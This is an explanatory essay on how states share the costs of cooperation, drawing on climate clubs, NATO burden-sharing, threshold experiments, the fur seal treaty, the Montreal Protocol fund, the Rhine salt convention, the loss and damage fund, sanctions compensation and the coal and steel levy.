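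Under the Kyoto Protocol, high-income countries agreed to limit their emissions to 5 per cent below 1990 levels between 2008 and 2012, according to *Climate Clubs to Overcome Free-Riding* in Issues in Science and Technology. In Foreign Affairs' *How to Fix Failing Global Climate Accords* (2020), the American economist William Nordhaus blamed the weakness of both Kyoto and the 2015 Paris agreement on voluntary arrangements that encourage free riding. He proposed a climate club, whose members cut their emissions and put a trade penalty on countries that don't join. Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, combined economic theory with an empirical model. In the model, the only stable groups without penalties cut emissions very little, but a large group became stable with small trade penalties. Nordhaus (2021), in *Dynamic climate clubs*, notes that the early models of such clubs covered only a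 single period, although a real club would have to last for decades.

Penalties also leave some costs uncovered, because they make staying out worse rather than making joining better. In the uneven version of the dye example, West's neighbours had to compensate it for its loss of $20 million a year. If they instead threaten it with $25 million of trade penalties, West will sign without being paid and be $20 million worse off than before anyone proposed a treaty. A cartel could use the same kind of threat to force a reluctant firm to join.

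The ten-state example also assumes that everyone can see which states are restraining themselves. A member that cheated secretly would save 2.5, the same as one that left, and nobody would know to penalise it. So a treaty must also meet a compliance condition, which is that obeying is worth more to a member than cheating secretly.

### Large allies and small ones

Real states are not equal, and sometimes one of them cares enough about a public good to provide much of it alone. Olson and Zeckhauser (1966), in *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, studied this in NATO, the military alliance between the United States, Canada and several European countries. Deterrence is largely a public good among allies. If NATO was already defending France and Germany against the Soviet Union, defending Belgium as well cost almost nothing more.

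In one hypothetical example, Big Atlantis would keep ten divisions of troops on its own, and Little Atlantis would keep four. When they form an alliance, Big counts Little's four divisions towards the ten it wants and cuts its own to six. Little then disbands its divisions, because Big's six are still more than the four it wanted. Big goes back to ten and provides the alliance's whole defence. In practice the split is less extreme, partly because a country that has already given up a lot for defence is less willing to give up more. The alliance also has too few troops in total, because each ally stops adding divisions when another is no longer worth its cost to that ally alone.

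Olson and Zeckhauser tested whether NATO members with larger economies spent a larger share of their national product on defence, using fourteen members in 1964. The United States spent 9 per cent, Germany 5.5 per cent, Belgium 3.7 per cent and Luxembourg 1.7 per cent. The rank correlation between the size of the economy and the share spent on defence was 0.49, where 1 means that the two rankings match exactly and 0 means that they are unrelated. In *Mancur Olson and the Tragedy of the Unbalanced Commons*, Zeckhauser recalls that the United States was contributing far more than its share even though the Soviet Union threatened it less than it threatened its allies.

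With only fourteen countries, a few can change the result a great deal. Portugal had the second-smallest economy but spent 7.7 per cent on defence while fighting an independence movement in Angola. Leaving out Portugal raises the correlation in Olson and Zeckhauser's table to about 0.73, and leaving out the United States and Luxembourg instead lowers it to about 0.19.

Their evidence from other organisations is similar. In 1961, larger members of the United Nations tended to come closer to paying their assigned contributions, with a correlation of 0.40 across 97 countries, even though countries that failed to pay could lose prestige and membership rights. For foreign aid, one set of figures showed a strong link between a donor's size and the share of its income it gave, while another showed a weaker link that could have been due to chance.

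The most useful comparison is with NATO's shared pipelines and supply depots, for which the allies agreed in advance what percentage of the cost each would pay. Norway's share was about 2 per cent, so another $100 million of pipeline cost it about $2 million, whereas another $100 million of Norwegian troops would have cost it the full amount. Here the pattern reversed, and countries with smaller incomes tended to pay a larger share of their income (the correlation was −0.54). Relative to its income, Norway paid about seven times as much as the United States. This suggests that the small allies contributed more when each extra dollar of their own brought in money from the others, and were not simply stingy. But they also had other reasons to contribute, since the facilities were in continental Europe and eventually belonged to the countries where they stood, and the sums were small compared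 with the cost of the armies.

Large allies have little power to make small ones pay more. A threat to abandon a small ally is not very credible, because its defeat would strengthen the common enemy. Olson and Zeckhauser suggest that allies who distrust one another may contribute more, because each then also wants an army for its own purposes.

The economists Todd Sandler and John Forbes reported in 1980 that the link between an ally's size and its burden had faded since the 1960s. How to measure that burden is disputed, because much American military spending serves purposes outside Europe. One explanation for the weaker link is that NATO came to rely more on conventional forces after 1967. Nuclear missiles protect all the allies, but troops also guard their own country's borders and help in its disasters. The theory therefore works best where contributors gain little beyond their share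 of the common benefit.

### When nobody knows where the danger begins

In the ten-state example, each state's restraint helps a little. Some dangers instead arrive suddenly once the world passes a certain point, as when a fishery collapses. If every state knows where that point is, the danger can act as a penalty on free riders, because one state's failure to contribute may bring disaster on all of them, including itself.

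Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested this with 400 students at the University of Magdeburg, who played in groups of ten. Each player could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each, and put them into a common pot. Every chip in the pot paid €0.05 to each player, but if the pot held fewer than 150 chips, every player lost €15. Before contributing, each player proposed a group target and pledged an individual contribution, neither of which was binding.

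If everyone puts in 15 chips, each player spends €6 and the group just reaches 150. A player who puts in nothing saves the €6 but loses the €15 and another €0.75 from the missing chips, so nobody gains by dropping out as long as everyone else contributes.

In another version, a computerised wheel picked the danger point at random between 100 and 200, after the players had contributed. Within that range, each extra chip reduced the chance of disaster by one percentage point, which was worth €0.15 to each player. With the usual €0.05 added, each chip was worth €0.20 to its buyer and €2 to the group. An expensive chip cost €1, so the group would gain if a player bought one, but a selfish player would not buy it.

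Barrett and Dannenberg also tried versions in which the size of the loss was uncertain, anywhere from €10 to €20. Ten groups played each version.

| What was uncertain | Average target proposed for the group | Average pledge per player | Average number of chips in the pot | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 151.9 | 14.7 | 150.9 | 8 of 10 |
| Size of the loss | 149.1 | 14.4 | 155.5 | 10 of 10 |
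| Danger point | 166.3 | 15.8 | 77.2 | 0 of 10 |
| Both | 167.0 | 15.5 | 79.9 | 0 of 10 |

Uncertainty about the size of the loss made no significant difference to contributions, but uncertainty about the danger point halved them. The players who did not know the danger point promised slightly more than the others and then gave far less. Around 80 per cent of them broke their pledges, compared with 2 per cent of those who knew it. Their most common contribution was still ten chips, the number they could buy cheaply, so they were not entirely selfish.

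Better science could help if it narrows the uncertainty enough. With the payoffs in this experiment, an expensive chip becomes worth its price to the person buying it once the range of possible danger points is narrower than about 16 chips. A later experiment by Barrett and Dannenberg, reported in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, strongly supported the prediction that cooperation succeeds when the range is narrower than such a dividing line and fails when it is wider. Even so, groups in these experiments cooperated more when the danger point was uncertain than when there was none, according to *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*.

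Student experiments are a good way to test the effect of changing the rules. Barrett and Dannenberg assigned the students to the different versions at random, gave them five practice rounds and never mentioned the climate, so the uncertainty very probably caused the collapse. But we cannot infer from the results how often states would fail. The students played for a few euros, anonymously and only once, and could exchange only two numbers before deciding. Governments deal with one another for decades and can send inspectors and threaten trade penalties, which might help them do better. They might also do worse, because some have much more to lose than others and ministers spend other people's money.

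Governments have behaved rather like the students at least once. In Copenhagen in 2009, they recognised a limit of 2°C on global warming, then pledged emissions cuts too small to meet it. Barrett and Dannenberg see this as consistent with their results. But the governments had other reasons to pledge so little, including a long quarrel over which countries should pay.

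## When have those who gain paid those who gave something up?

Governments have occasionally settled disputes like the one that delayed them in Copenhagen. In 1911, countries with herds of fur seals agreed to pay others to stop hunting the seals at sea, and since 1991 rich countries have paid poorer ones to give up chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Both arrangements largely worked. A treaty on salt in the Rhine also used payments but achieved very little. The United Nations fund for climate damage had paid out nothing by mid-November 2026.

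### Why countries shared their sealskins

Northern fur seals spend most of the year in the open ocean and come ashore in summer to breed on a few islands in the North Pacific. The largest herd bred on the Pribilof Islands, which the United States bought from Russia with the rest of Alaska in 1867. Others bred on Russia's Commander Islands and on Robben Island, which Japan took from Russia in 1905.

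Hunters on land could choose which seals to kill. Because one bull mates with dozens of females, they could take young males without reducing the number of pups. Hunters at sea shot any seal that surfaced, and most were female. Killing a mother could also kill her unborn pup and leave another to starve on the beach. Many of the seals sank before the crew could reach them, so the fleets killed far more than they sold.

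The United States tried to stop this by seizing Canadian ships, but in 1893 an arbitration tribunal in Paris decided that the United States did not own seals more than three miles from shore. The tribunal set a closed season and a protected zone for American and British ships, which left Japanese ships free to hunt. In 1897 the United States, Japan and Russia signed a *Convention for the preservation of the fur seal and sea otter*, but it needed the agreement of Great Britain, which then conducted Canada's foreign affairs, and Britain disapproved. Canada had a sealing fleet but no breeding islands, so it would have lost its whole catch under a ban on hunting at sea. By 1911 the Pribilof herd had fallen from perhaps two million or more to around 200,000.

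The four governments reached agreement in Washington that July. The *Convention Respecting Measures for the Preservation and Protection of the Fur Seals* (1911) banned hunting at sea north of the 30th parallel, except by Indigenous people using canoes and traditional weapons. In return for the catch they gave up, Canada and Japan received a share of the skins that others took on land. Japan also shared the skins from its own small herd.

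| Where the seals were killed | Canada's share | Japan's share | Russia's share | United States' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American islands | 15% | 15% | none | 70% |
| Russian islands | 15% | 15% | 70% | none |
| Japanese islands | 10% | 70% | 10% | 10% |

These shares were worth little at first. The Americans took about 13,000 skins on the Pribilofs in 1910, so a 15 per cent share was about 2,000. The United States therefore paid Britain and Japan $200,000 each when the treaty took effect, as an advance that it could recover, with interest, by keeping some of their skins later. It also kept the right to suspend the killing so that the herd could grow, and Congress stopped commercial killing for five years from 1912. The treaty guaranteed Canada and Japan at least 1,000 American skins each a year, or $10,000 each a year if the United States banned killing altogether, though the United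 States could recover this money from later skins too. It could stop killing without paying anything only if the herd fell below 100,000.

A share in the harvest gave Canada and Japan a reason to want a large herd, but not enough reason to stop hunting at sea. By Olson's formula, a country with 15 per cent of the land harvest would keep hunting at sea until the loss to that harvest was nearly seven times what the hunt brought in. So the treaty also needed penalties. Its members closed their ports to ships that hunted seals at sea and banned imports of skins without an official mark from the country where the seals bred. London was the centre of the sealskin trade, so an unmarked skin had few buyers. The United States, Russia and Japan also had to patrol the waters around their herds, which put most of the cost of enforcement on the countries that gained most from it.

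The Pribilof herd grew to well over a million by the 1940s. Killing on land continued during that time, so the end of the hunt at sea very probably explains most of the recovery. In 1940 the United States took more than 60,000 skins, so Canada and Japan were each due more than 9,000. The Unangan islanders who did the killing on the Pribilofs did less well. They worked under the close control of government agents, and in 1979 they received $8.5 million for their treatment between 1870 and 1946.

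Japan gave notice in October 1940 that it would leave, and the treaty ended a year later. Japan complained that the larger herd was eating fish its fishermen wanted, a loss the treaty did not cover. Growing hostility between Japan and the United States probably contributed too. In 1957 the United States, Canada, Japan and the Soviet Union signed the *Interim Convention on Conservation of North Pacific Fur Seals*, which again gave Canada and Japan 15 per cent shares. Apart from traditional Indigenous hunting, it allowed killing at sea only for research, at first up to 2,500 seals a year in the eastern Pacific and 2,200 in the western. The convention lapsed in 1984 because the US Senate did not approve an extension. By then many Americans objected to killing seals at all, and without the killing there were no skins to share.

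### Paying factories to change chemicals

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that destroy the ozone shielding people from ultraviolet light, such as the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) then used in refrigerators and foam. Rich countries had a great deal to gain. In the late 1980s the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the protocol would bring the United States benefits of $3,575 billion by 2165, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer, at a cost of $21 billion. China and India had far fewer refrigerators and wanted more. They joined only after other governments promised, in London in 1990, to pay for them to replace these chemicals.

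The Multilateral Fund, which governments set up to keep that promise, pays the "agreed incremental costs" of developing countries. These are the extra costs of obeying the protocol compared with carrying on as before. The fund also pays to train people who service cooling equipment, according to Mint's *Kigali Amendment at 10* (2026). For a factory, the calculation is roughly

grant = (extra cost of equipment + extra running costs for a limited period − savings) × share of the factory not owned by firms from rich countries

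Suppose a refrigerator factory uses 60 tonnes of CFCs a year. Its new equipment costs $900,000, but $200,000 of that pays for a bigger production line, which the fund does not cover. The new refrigerant adds $100,000 to running costs over the period the fund counts, and the factory saves $50,000 elsewhere. The extra cost is $750,000, or $12.50 per kilogram of CFCs, which is below the fund's ceiling of $13.76 for household refrigerators. If a firm from a rich country owns 40 per cent of the factory, the fund pays only the other 60 per cent of the extra cost, or $450,000.

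Developed countries contribute to the fund roughly in proportion to their United Nations dues, and had paid in about $5 billion by the mid-2020s. A committee of seven members from developing countries and seven from developed countries approves the spending. It normally decides by consensus. If it votes, a proposal needs two-thirds of all votes and a majority within each group, so neither group can outvote the other.

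The protocol also restricted trade with countries that stayed out. Members stopped importing CFCs from them in 1990 and exporting CFCs to them in 1993, and banned imports of products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. A country that had not joined could avoid these bans by showing that it obeyed the protocol's limits. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had joined. It is hard to separate the effects of the money, the trade bans and the arrival of affordable substitutes. But the London bargain is good evidence that China and India would not have joined as early without the money.

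Countries have since phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026). In the Kigali Amendment of 2016, they also agreed to cut back hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which had replaced many of the older chemicals. HFCs do not deplete the ozone layer, but they are powerful greenhouse gases.

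The governments renew the fund every three years. Their expert panel estimated that developing countries would need between $1.230 billion and $1.692 billion for 2027–2029, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda: Kigali Amendment Faces Crucial Test As Countries Negotiate Funding* (2026). In November 2026 the governments agreed on $695 million, $360 million of it new and $335 million left over from earlier years, according to the Ozone Secretariat. That is 28 per cent less than the record $965 million for 2024–2026 and at most 57 per cent of the estimated need. The cut looks less severe given the leftover money, which suggests that the fund had more than it could use in time. But if the panel's estimate is right, developing countries will have to delay some of the work or pay for it themselves.

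### Victims who paid the polluter

The Netherlands suffered most from salt pollution in the Rhine and paid the largest share of the cost of reducing it. State-owned potash mines in Alsace, in eastern France, dumped waste salt into the river, and German mines and factories also discharged salt. Downstream, the salt harmed Dutch water companies, which drew drinking water from the Rhine, and growers, who used the water in their greenhouses.

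In the chlorides convention of 1976, France agreed to pump brine deep underground to cut the mines' discharge by 60 kilograms of chloride per second, beginning with 20. The first stage was to cost 132 million French francs. The Netherlands would pay 34 per cent, France and Germany 30 per cent each, and Switzerland 6 per cent. The Dutch could not make France stop, so they may have preferred paying a third of the cost to putting up with the salt.

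The payment covered the cost of the wells but included nothing for the people who lived near them. Alsatians feared that the brine would leak into their groundwater, and in 1979 the French government withdrew the convention from parliament. The Netherlands recalled its ambassador in protest. The convention came into force only in 1985, and France made the first cut in 1987, by piling salt on land instead of pumping it underground. This cut of 20 kilograms per second removed about 6 per cent of the chloride that the river carried into the Netherlands, which had been more than 300 kilograms per second.

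In 1991 the governments replaced the rest of the plan with a more modest one and divided the cost in the same proportions. Under the new plan, France stored salt only when the river was too salty at the Dutch border. The larger improvement came as the mines wound down, and the last of them closed in 2002. France and the Netherlands were still arguing about the accounts in 2004, when an arbitration tribunal ruled on how much France had to repay and said that the polluter-pays principle was not part of general international law.

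A few Dutch nurseries instead sued the mines over the pollution. In 1976 the European Court of Justice allowed them to bring the case in the Netherlands, where the damage occurred. In 1988 the Dutch Supreme Court held the mines liable to compensate them, although the Dutch government had agreed to help pay the mines.

### A fund with no exchange behind it

At a climate conference in Egypt in 2022, developing countries won agreement to create the Fund for Responding to Loss and Damage. The fund is meant to help them recover from climate damage that has already happened or that they cannot avoid, such as destruction by storms or loss of land to the sea. Many had wanted reparations from the countries that emitted the most, but CNA's *UN climate disaster fund moves to provide US$20 million in aid* (2026) notes that these were never paid. When governments adopted the Paris agreement in 2015, they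 stated that its article on loss and damage created no basis for liability or compensation. Contributions to the fund are therefore voluntary and don't depend on what a country emits.

Rich countries had pledged $822 million to the loss and damage fund by November 2026. AFP's *After Nepal floods, loss and damage fund seeks way forward* (2026) reports that the fund had received 176 requests totalling $2.8 billion and had not yet paid out any money. In July, the board considered projects in only four countries ready for approval, and it put off its first awards, worth $92 million, until December. UA.News' *UN fund earmarks $20 million for Nepal after floods* (2026) reports that the fund had about $350 million available to distribute.

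The need is much larger than the requests, although estimates are rough. Anil Markandya and Mikel González-Eguino estimated in 2019 that developing countries would suffer $290 billion to $580 billion of unavoidable climate damage a year by 2030. Pledges so far total less than 0.3 per cent of the lower figure. Even if the damage were much smaller, the pledges would leave most of it uncovered. Charities and vulnerable countries are asking for tens of billions of dollars a year, according to AFP's report on the fund, *Après la crue au Népal, le fonds pertes et dommages* (Boursorama, 2026).

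Floods in Nepal in August 2026 killed more than 1,400 people and left over 5,000 missing. At an extraordinary meeting in October, the board set aside $20 million for the country, the most it allows for one application. Nepal's government put the cost of rebuilding at $4.78 billion, so the grant would cover about 0.4 per cent of it, and Nepal still had to submit a proposal to receive any of the money. Pakistan's representative wanted the board to learn from the case and create a way to pay quickly after disasters, but the German and Czech representatives said the case should set no precedent.

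Governments argued about the fund again at the climate conference in Antalya, Turkey, that November. *Loss and damage negotiations expose continuing divide over finance* (Hong, 2026), written for the advocacy group Third World Network, reports that the poorest countries asked for a text calling on developed countries to provide new grants. By the end, according to Hong, the text no longer even mentioned the importance of adequate and predictable resources.

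The countries that received payment under the seal treaty and the Montreal Protocol could otherwise have kept hunting seals or making CFCs. Nepal has no comparable concession to offer donors. They would gain little except goodwill by paying it, and each can leave the others to pay. Donors do, however, send humanitarian aid and reconstruction money by other routes, and the fund's Norwegian co-chair told AFP that no single fund could meet the whole demand.

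### Threats, baselines and donors who stop paying

Paying for restraint can encourage others to threaten harm. Once Canada was receiving skins for keeping its ships in port, a country that had never hunted seals might have fitted out a fleet and asked for a share. The import ban discouraged this because the newcomer would have struggled to sell its catch. The Multilateral Fund uses cut-off dates, and paid nothing to convert CFC production lines installed after July 1995. The danger was small on the Rhine because salt was a by-product of potash mining, and nobody would have opened a mine to collect a share of 132 million francs. The loss and damage fund avoids the problem by paying those who suffer the harm rather than those who cause it.

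A related problem is the baseline, the level of harm from which a payer measures improvement. The worst failure came under the Kyoto Protocol, which let factories in developing countries earn carbon credits by destroying HFC-23, a very powerful greenhouse gas produced as waste when making the refrigerant HCFC-22. Michael Wara estimated in *Nature* in 2007 that the necessary equipment would cost less than €100 million, but the credits would be worth €4.7 billion by 2012. Some factories could earn almost twice as much from destroying the waste as from selling the refrigerant. The rules limited credits according to past production, but later monitoring suggested that some factories still produced more waste when they could earn credits for it. The European Union stopped accepting these credits in 2013.

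The Multilateral Fund pays the cost of a change rather than a market price for its result, so there is much less profit in exaggerating, though some incentive remains. The Kigali Amendment's limits for India and several other countries depend partly on their HFC use between 2024 and 2026, so heavy use in those years gives them a higher limit later. Governments' reports can also be wrong. Scientists announced in 2018 that emissions of one CFC had been rising for several years, and they traced much of the increase to eastern China, where the fund had paid to end production. The emissions fell after the Chinese government acted against illegal producers. There is now a similar gap between the HFC-23 emissions that governments report and those that scientists observe in the atmosphere. In November 2026 the protocol's members encouraged one another to share data voluntarily and asked for more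 research, but could not agree on arrangements for new monitoring stations.

The seal treaty hardly needed a baseline, because officials could count the skins on the beach. The Rhine convention fixed the contributions in advance, which prevented France from inflating them afterwards but led to the long dispute over money France had not spent. The loss and damage fund limits each application to $20 million, so the share of a flood that was due to climate change would rarely affect the amount.

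Donors can also stop paying. The United States had a good reason to deliver the skins every year, because Canada and Japan could have sent their fleets back to sea if it had withheld them. Under the Montreal Protocol, developing countries can say they are unable to meet their obligations because the money has not arrived, and the other members must then consider what to do before treating them as in breach. The recipients' threat to stop complying weakens as the work proceeds, since a factory that has already changed its equipment is unlikely to change it back. On the Rhine, by contrast, the Netherlands was willing to pay but France was slow to act.

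The loss and damage fund has no protection of this kind. Its rules don't penalise donors that give nothing, and several governments are short of money or would rather spend it at home. Eckstein (2026) reports in *Multilateral climate funds* that important donors are cutting their climate funding, and that Germany missed its own €6 billion target for 2025.

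## Who pays when a joint measure hurts some members more than others?

Donors to a climate fund get little in return, so they can stop paying without much risk. Governments that impose economic sanctions have more reason to help one another. Sanctions restrict trade or finance to change another state's behaviour. Like export controls on computer chips, they cost some participants much more than others. A country bordering the target usually loses the most trade. It also controls the roads and ports that smugglers would use, so the other governments often need its cooperation most.

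A country hurt by sanctions is usually already a member of the organisation that orders them, so it lacks the bargaining position that Canada and Japan had before the seal treaty. It must obey whether or not anyone compensates it. But if obeying costs too much, its customs officers may stop checking shipments carefully.

### Eggs, bacon and the League of Nations

Article 16 of the Covenant of the League of Nations required members to cut off trade with any member that went to war in breach of the Covenant. Its third paragraph added that they would "mutually support one another" to keep their losses small. The clause was seriously tested only once, after Italy invaded Ethiopia in October 1935.

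Governments immediately disagreed about what support meant. According to the Evening Post's *A Deadlock* (1935), Greece, backed by the Soviet Union and Turkey, proposed financial compensation for countries that lost Italian trade. Britain opposed compensation and tariff preferences, and suggested that League members give one another larger import quotas instead. Romania's delegate, Nicolae Titulescu, repeated his country's demand for compensation and walked out.

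The text that governments adopted the next day was close to the British position. *Documents Relating to the Italo-Ethiopian Conflict* (Canada, Secretary of State for External Affairs, 1936) reproduces it as Proposal V. Governments would try to buy from one another what they had been buying from Italy, without committing to any particular amount, and would negotiate with any participant that had lost sales. They would also look for ways to import less from League members that stayed out of the sanctions, so that those members would not profit from the trade others gave up. If trade measures fell short, they would examine financial help. Forty-six governments had accepted the proposal by the end of January 1936, nearly as many as had accepted the sanctions.

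Yugoslavia had the strongest claim, since Italy had been buying between a fifth and a quarter of its exports. *Italy, Yugoslavia and United Kingdom Trade*, in Hansard, the official record of the British parliament, shows that those sales fell from 171 million dinars in the first quarter of 1935 to 17.5 million in the first quarter of 1936. At the exchange rates of the time, they fell from about £800,000 to about £80,000.

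Britain responded by lowering its duties on Yugoslav eggs and poultry and admitting more bacon. Between January and April 1936, it imported about £30,000 more in eggs and bacon from Yugoslavia than a year earlier but about £33,000 less in poultry, so the total did not grow. The lower duties may have let Yugoslav farmers earn more on each bird, and the government said it could not value the concessions exactly. But any such gain could not plausibly have come close to the £720,000 of Italian trade that Yugoslavia had lost in a single quarter.

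Britain gave little help, and some of it came at other countries' expense. Earl Stanhope, a junior foreign minister, told the House of Lords that half of the extra bacon displaced British supplies and half displaced other exporters' supplies (Hansard, 1936). France had helped too, though less, and three more countries had asked Britain for compensation. In the same debate, Lord Newton complained that Britain was paying for other countries to impose "sanctions on the cheap". He said that if anyone deserved compensation, it was British traders. British exports of home-produced goods to Italy had indeed fallen from £2.4 million to about £108,000 a quarter.

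Italy conquered Ethiopia in May 1936, and the League ended the sanctions that July, so mutual support had only eight months to work. Meanwhile Germany, which had left the League, bought much of what Yugoslavia could no longer sell to Italy, and Yugoslav farmers came to depend on sales to Germany.

### A right to consult

The United Nations Charter of 1945 also requires members to assist one another in carrying out the Security Council's measures. Under Article 50, any state with "special economic problems" caused by the measures may consult the Council about a solution, but the article doesn't require the Council to find one or anyone to pay for it.

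In 1967, after the United Nations Security Council imposed sanctions on the white minority government of Southern Rhodesia, Portugal asked it to arrange the compensation to which it said Mozambique, then a Portuguese colony, had a right. The United Nations' *Economic Assistance to States Affected by the Implementation of the Security Council Resolutions* (1993) reports that the Council took no specific action. Portugal was itself helping Rhodesia to evade the sanctions. The Council did help Zambia, which had relied on Rhodesian railways. It sent a mission to work out what new transport routes Zambia needed, and by November 1973 donors had covered that year's capital costs. In later years a United Nations body repeatedly expressed concern that the aid was too small.

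Appeals to donors may work for one or two sympathetic countries at a time. After the Council banned trade with Iraq in August 1990, 21 states invoked Article 50 and put their combined losses at more than $30 billion. The Council's sanctions committee dealt with Jordan first, then set up a working group to hear the other 20. In every case the committee recognised an urgent need and appealed to donors. In March 1991 the 21 states jointly wrote that the response had not matched their needs.

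The $30 billion was the claimants' own estimate, and they had a strong incentive to overstate it. It is also hard to separate the effects of an embargo from those of a war and a jump in the oil price. The United Nations report could not establish how much compensation the claimants had received, because donors often counted aid they had already planned. It concluded that the organisation had no mechanism for applying Article 50 "effectively and systematically".

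Several governments proposed a compensation fund, and some of them wanted members to pay into it on the same scale as for peacekeeping. The United States then paid roughly 30 per cent of peacekeeping costs, so its share of the Iraq claims would have been about $9 billion. Other governments replied that no state is owed compensation for meeting an obligation under the Charter, and that if the Council had to find the money first, it might be unable to act, leaving force as the alternative.

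This is a serious objection, because sanctions are often valuable when a quick response might avert a war. But without a fund, the cost stays with countries that mostly have no seat on the Council, and the members who vote for sanctions can ignore it. Compulsory contributions would have made those members pay part of that cost, which is the best argument for the fund and probably one reason it was never set up.

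### Why Egypt was paid

Some of the countries hurt by the Iraq embargo received large sums through a body outside the United Nations. The United States set up the Gulf Crisis Financial Coordination Group in 1990 to collect promises of aid, mainly for Egypt, Jordan and Turkey, which became known as the front-line states. The US Treasury chaired and staffed the group, and any country that gave aid could join.

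By November donors had committed $10.4 billion to the three, according to Hansard (1990). American officials were by then thinking of a higher figure. The Los Angeles Times' *Aid OKd for Nations Hurt by Embargo* reports that they had first sought $10.5 billion and then considered $12 billion to $14 billion, because oil had become dearer. In January 1991 a British minister gave the total for all recipients as $13.4 billion, for payment by the end of the year, as Hansard (1991) records:

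| Who promised the money | Amount | Who was to receive it | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gulf states | $8.8 billion | Egypt, Jordan and Turkey | $10.5 billion |
| Japan | $2.0 billion | Other badly affected countries | $2.9 billion |
| Others | $2.6 billion | | |

Egypt and Turkey, two of the three main recipients, were not among the 21 states that invoked Article 50, the procedure that the Charter provides. Twenty of those 21 states were left to compete for what remained.

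These figures are pledges, and some were worth less than they appear. MERIP's *Arab Economics After the Gulf War* (1991) reports that Saudi Arabia was slow to pay the cash it had pledged to states hurt by the embargo. Saudi Arabia and Kuwait also wrote off $6.6 billion of Egyptian debt, but Egypt would never have repaid some of it. The European Community's $685 million consisted of grants of $240 million to Egypt and $205 million to Jordan, and an interest-free loan of $240 million to Turkey, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Gulf War*. The World Bank and IMF's *Coordination of Development Assistance in the Middle East Region* notes that in March 1991 the group agreed to keep checking what donors had paid.

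Even so, this was far more than the League had managed, and the reasons are fairly clear. Iraq had just overrun one Gulf state and might have attacked another, so the main donors were paying for their own defence, while high oil prices were raising their income. The United States needed Egyptian troops and wanted Turkey to keep Iraq's oil pipeline shut. It also had the influence to press donors for money.

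For the same motives, donors gave political loyalty as much weight as economic loss. Gulf governments gave little to Jordan, whose king they thought too friendly to Iraq, and the United States cut its aid to Yemen after Yemen voted against the use of force. A member of the House of Lords asked whether the group should come under the United Nations, since the US Treasury's first responsibility was to the United States. The government replied that this would serve "no useful purpose", according to another answer in Hansard (1991).

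Yugoslavia's neighbours had no such patrons. The Security Council banned nearly all trade with Serbia and Montenegro in 1992, and closed a main route between south-eastern Europe and its customers further west. The United Nations lists eight states that asked for help under Article 50: Albania, Bulgaria, Hungary, Macedonia, Romania, Slovakia, Uganda and Ukraine. Uganda asked because a Yugoslav firm had stopped building one of its roads. The worst affected states claimed losses in the billions of dollars. The Council set up a working group and sent out letters of appeal, as it had for Iraq, and by the autumn of 1993 the Secretary-General had replies from 11 states and 16 international organisations. International lenders offered help, but mostly through their ordinary programmes, and no rich government chaired a group to raise new money.

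None of the richer countries felt that its survival depended on the Bulgarian border. Bulgaria and Romania also hoped to join Western institutions, which may have made donors confident that they would broadly comply without payment. RFE/RL (2000) reported that Bulgaria, Romania and Ukraine were still complaining of the effects in October 2000. Turkey was too, despite the Gulf money, and estimated that it had lost $30 billion over ten years of sanctions on Iraq, as much as all 21 claimants together had estimated in the first months.

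An alternative to compensating a neighbour is to let it break the rules. The sanctions committee for Iraq knew that Jordan was still importing Iraqi oil and did not stop it. This spared Jordan some of its losses at no cost to donors, but it gave Iraq an income. A better alternative is to design sanctions that do less harm to bystanders. According to the United Nations (2000), an expert group recommended that United Nations staff monitor the effects on other countries from the start, and that the Secretary-General appoint a special representative in the worst cases. Since the 1990s, the Council has mostly preferred arms embargoes, asset freezes and bans on particular goods to bans on all trade, which has probably helped neighbouring countries more than Article 50 has.

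### A levy on coal and steel

The European Coal and Steel Community, which began work in 1952, had an income that didn't depend on appeals for money. Its six members (Belgium, France, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and West Germany) removed the tariffs and quotas on coal and steel between them. They expected some mines and steelworks to be unable to compete, and the founding treaty provided for their workers.

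The money came from a levy on every ton of coal and steel that the members' firms produced. The treaty capped it at 1 per cent of the average value of output unless governments agreed to more, and in the 1950s the rate never exceeded 0.9 per cent. The Community's executive, the High Authority, collected it directly from the firms, so national parliaments did not have to approve the money each year. Workers received aid from their own governments, and the Community contributed to the cost of these schemes, as Hansard (1981) explains. The aid supported them while they looked for work, retrained or moved.

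By March 1960 the High Authority had provided $42.5 million for about 110,000 workers at 127 firms, according to a document in the archive of CVCE (1997), a research centre on European integration. The governments concerned had added at least as much again. Together that comes to at least $770 for each worker. Most of them were coal miners:

| Country | Miners covered by requests | High Authority money | Money per miner |
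|---|---|---|---|
| West Germany | 54,265 | $16.9 million | about $310 |
| Belgium | 25,650 | $11.1 million | about $430 |
| France | 6,654 | $1.5 million | about $230 |
| Italy | 5,285 | $2.2 million | about $420 |

Later figures, which count people helped rather than requests, suggest that the aid reached a large share of those who lost their jobs. According to a document of October 1965, also held by CVCE (1997), 86.5 per cent of redundant coal miners in France and 82 per cent in Belgium had received it. In West Germany the share was no more than half, although the number of people, 38,960, was the highest of any country. Jobs were plentiful there at the time, so many miners may have found new work without help.

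Belgium's mines received separate support because their coal cost much more to dig than German or Dutch coal. For five years, mines in countries with below-average costs paid an extra levy, which went mainly to the Belgian mines so that they could lower their prices. The levy was capped at 1.5 per cent of a mine's coal revenue in the first year, and the cap fell by 0.3 percentage points each year. A German mine that sold $10 million of coal a year therefore paid at most $150,000 in the first year and $450,000 over the five years. The Belgian government had to match what its mines received.

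This support was less successful than the aid to workers. It was supposed to give the Belgian mines time to modernise or close, but it also made closing less urgent, and many of the highest-cost pits were still open when demand for coal collapsed in 1958. Belgian miners went on strike against closures the next year, and the High Authority then had to temporarily protect the Belgian market from other members' coal. The aid to workers did not reduce the pressure to close mines, because workers received it only after losing their jobs.

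The levy spread the cost of the common market among the firms that traded in it, including those that gained from Belgian and Italian closures. It put much less of that cost on the ministers who had created the market, though they had to pay half of the workers' aid from their own budgets. The Community could raise the levy only because its members had given it the power to tax two industries. Neither the League nor the United Nations has ever had a power to tax.

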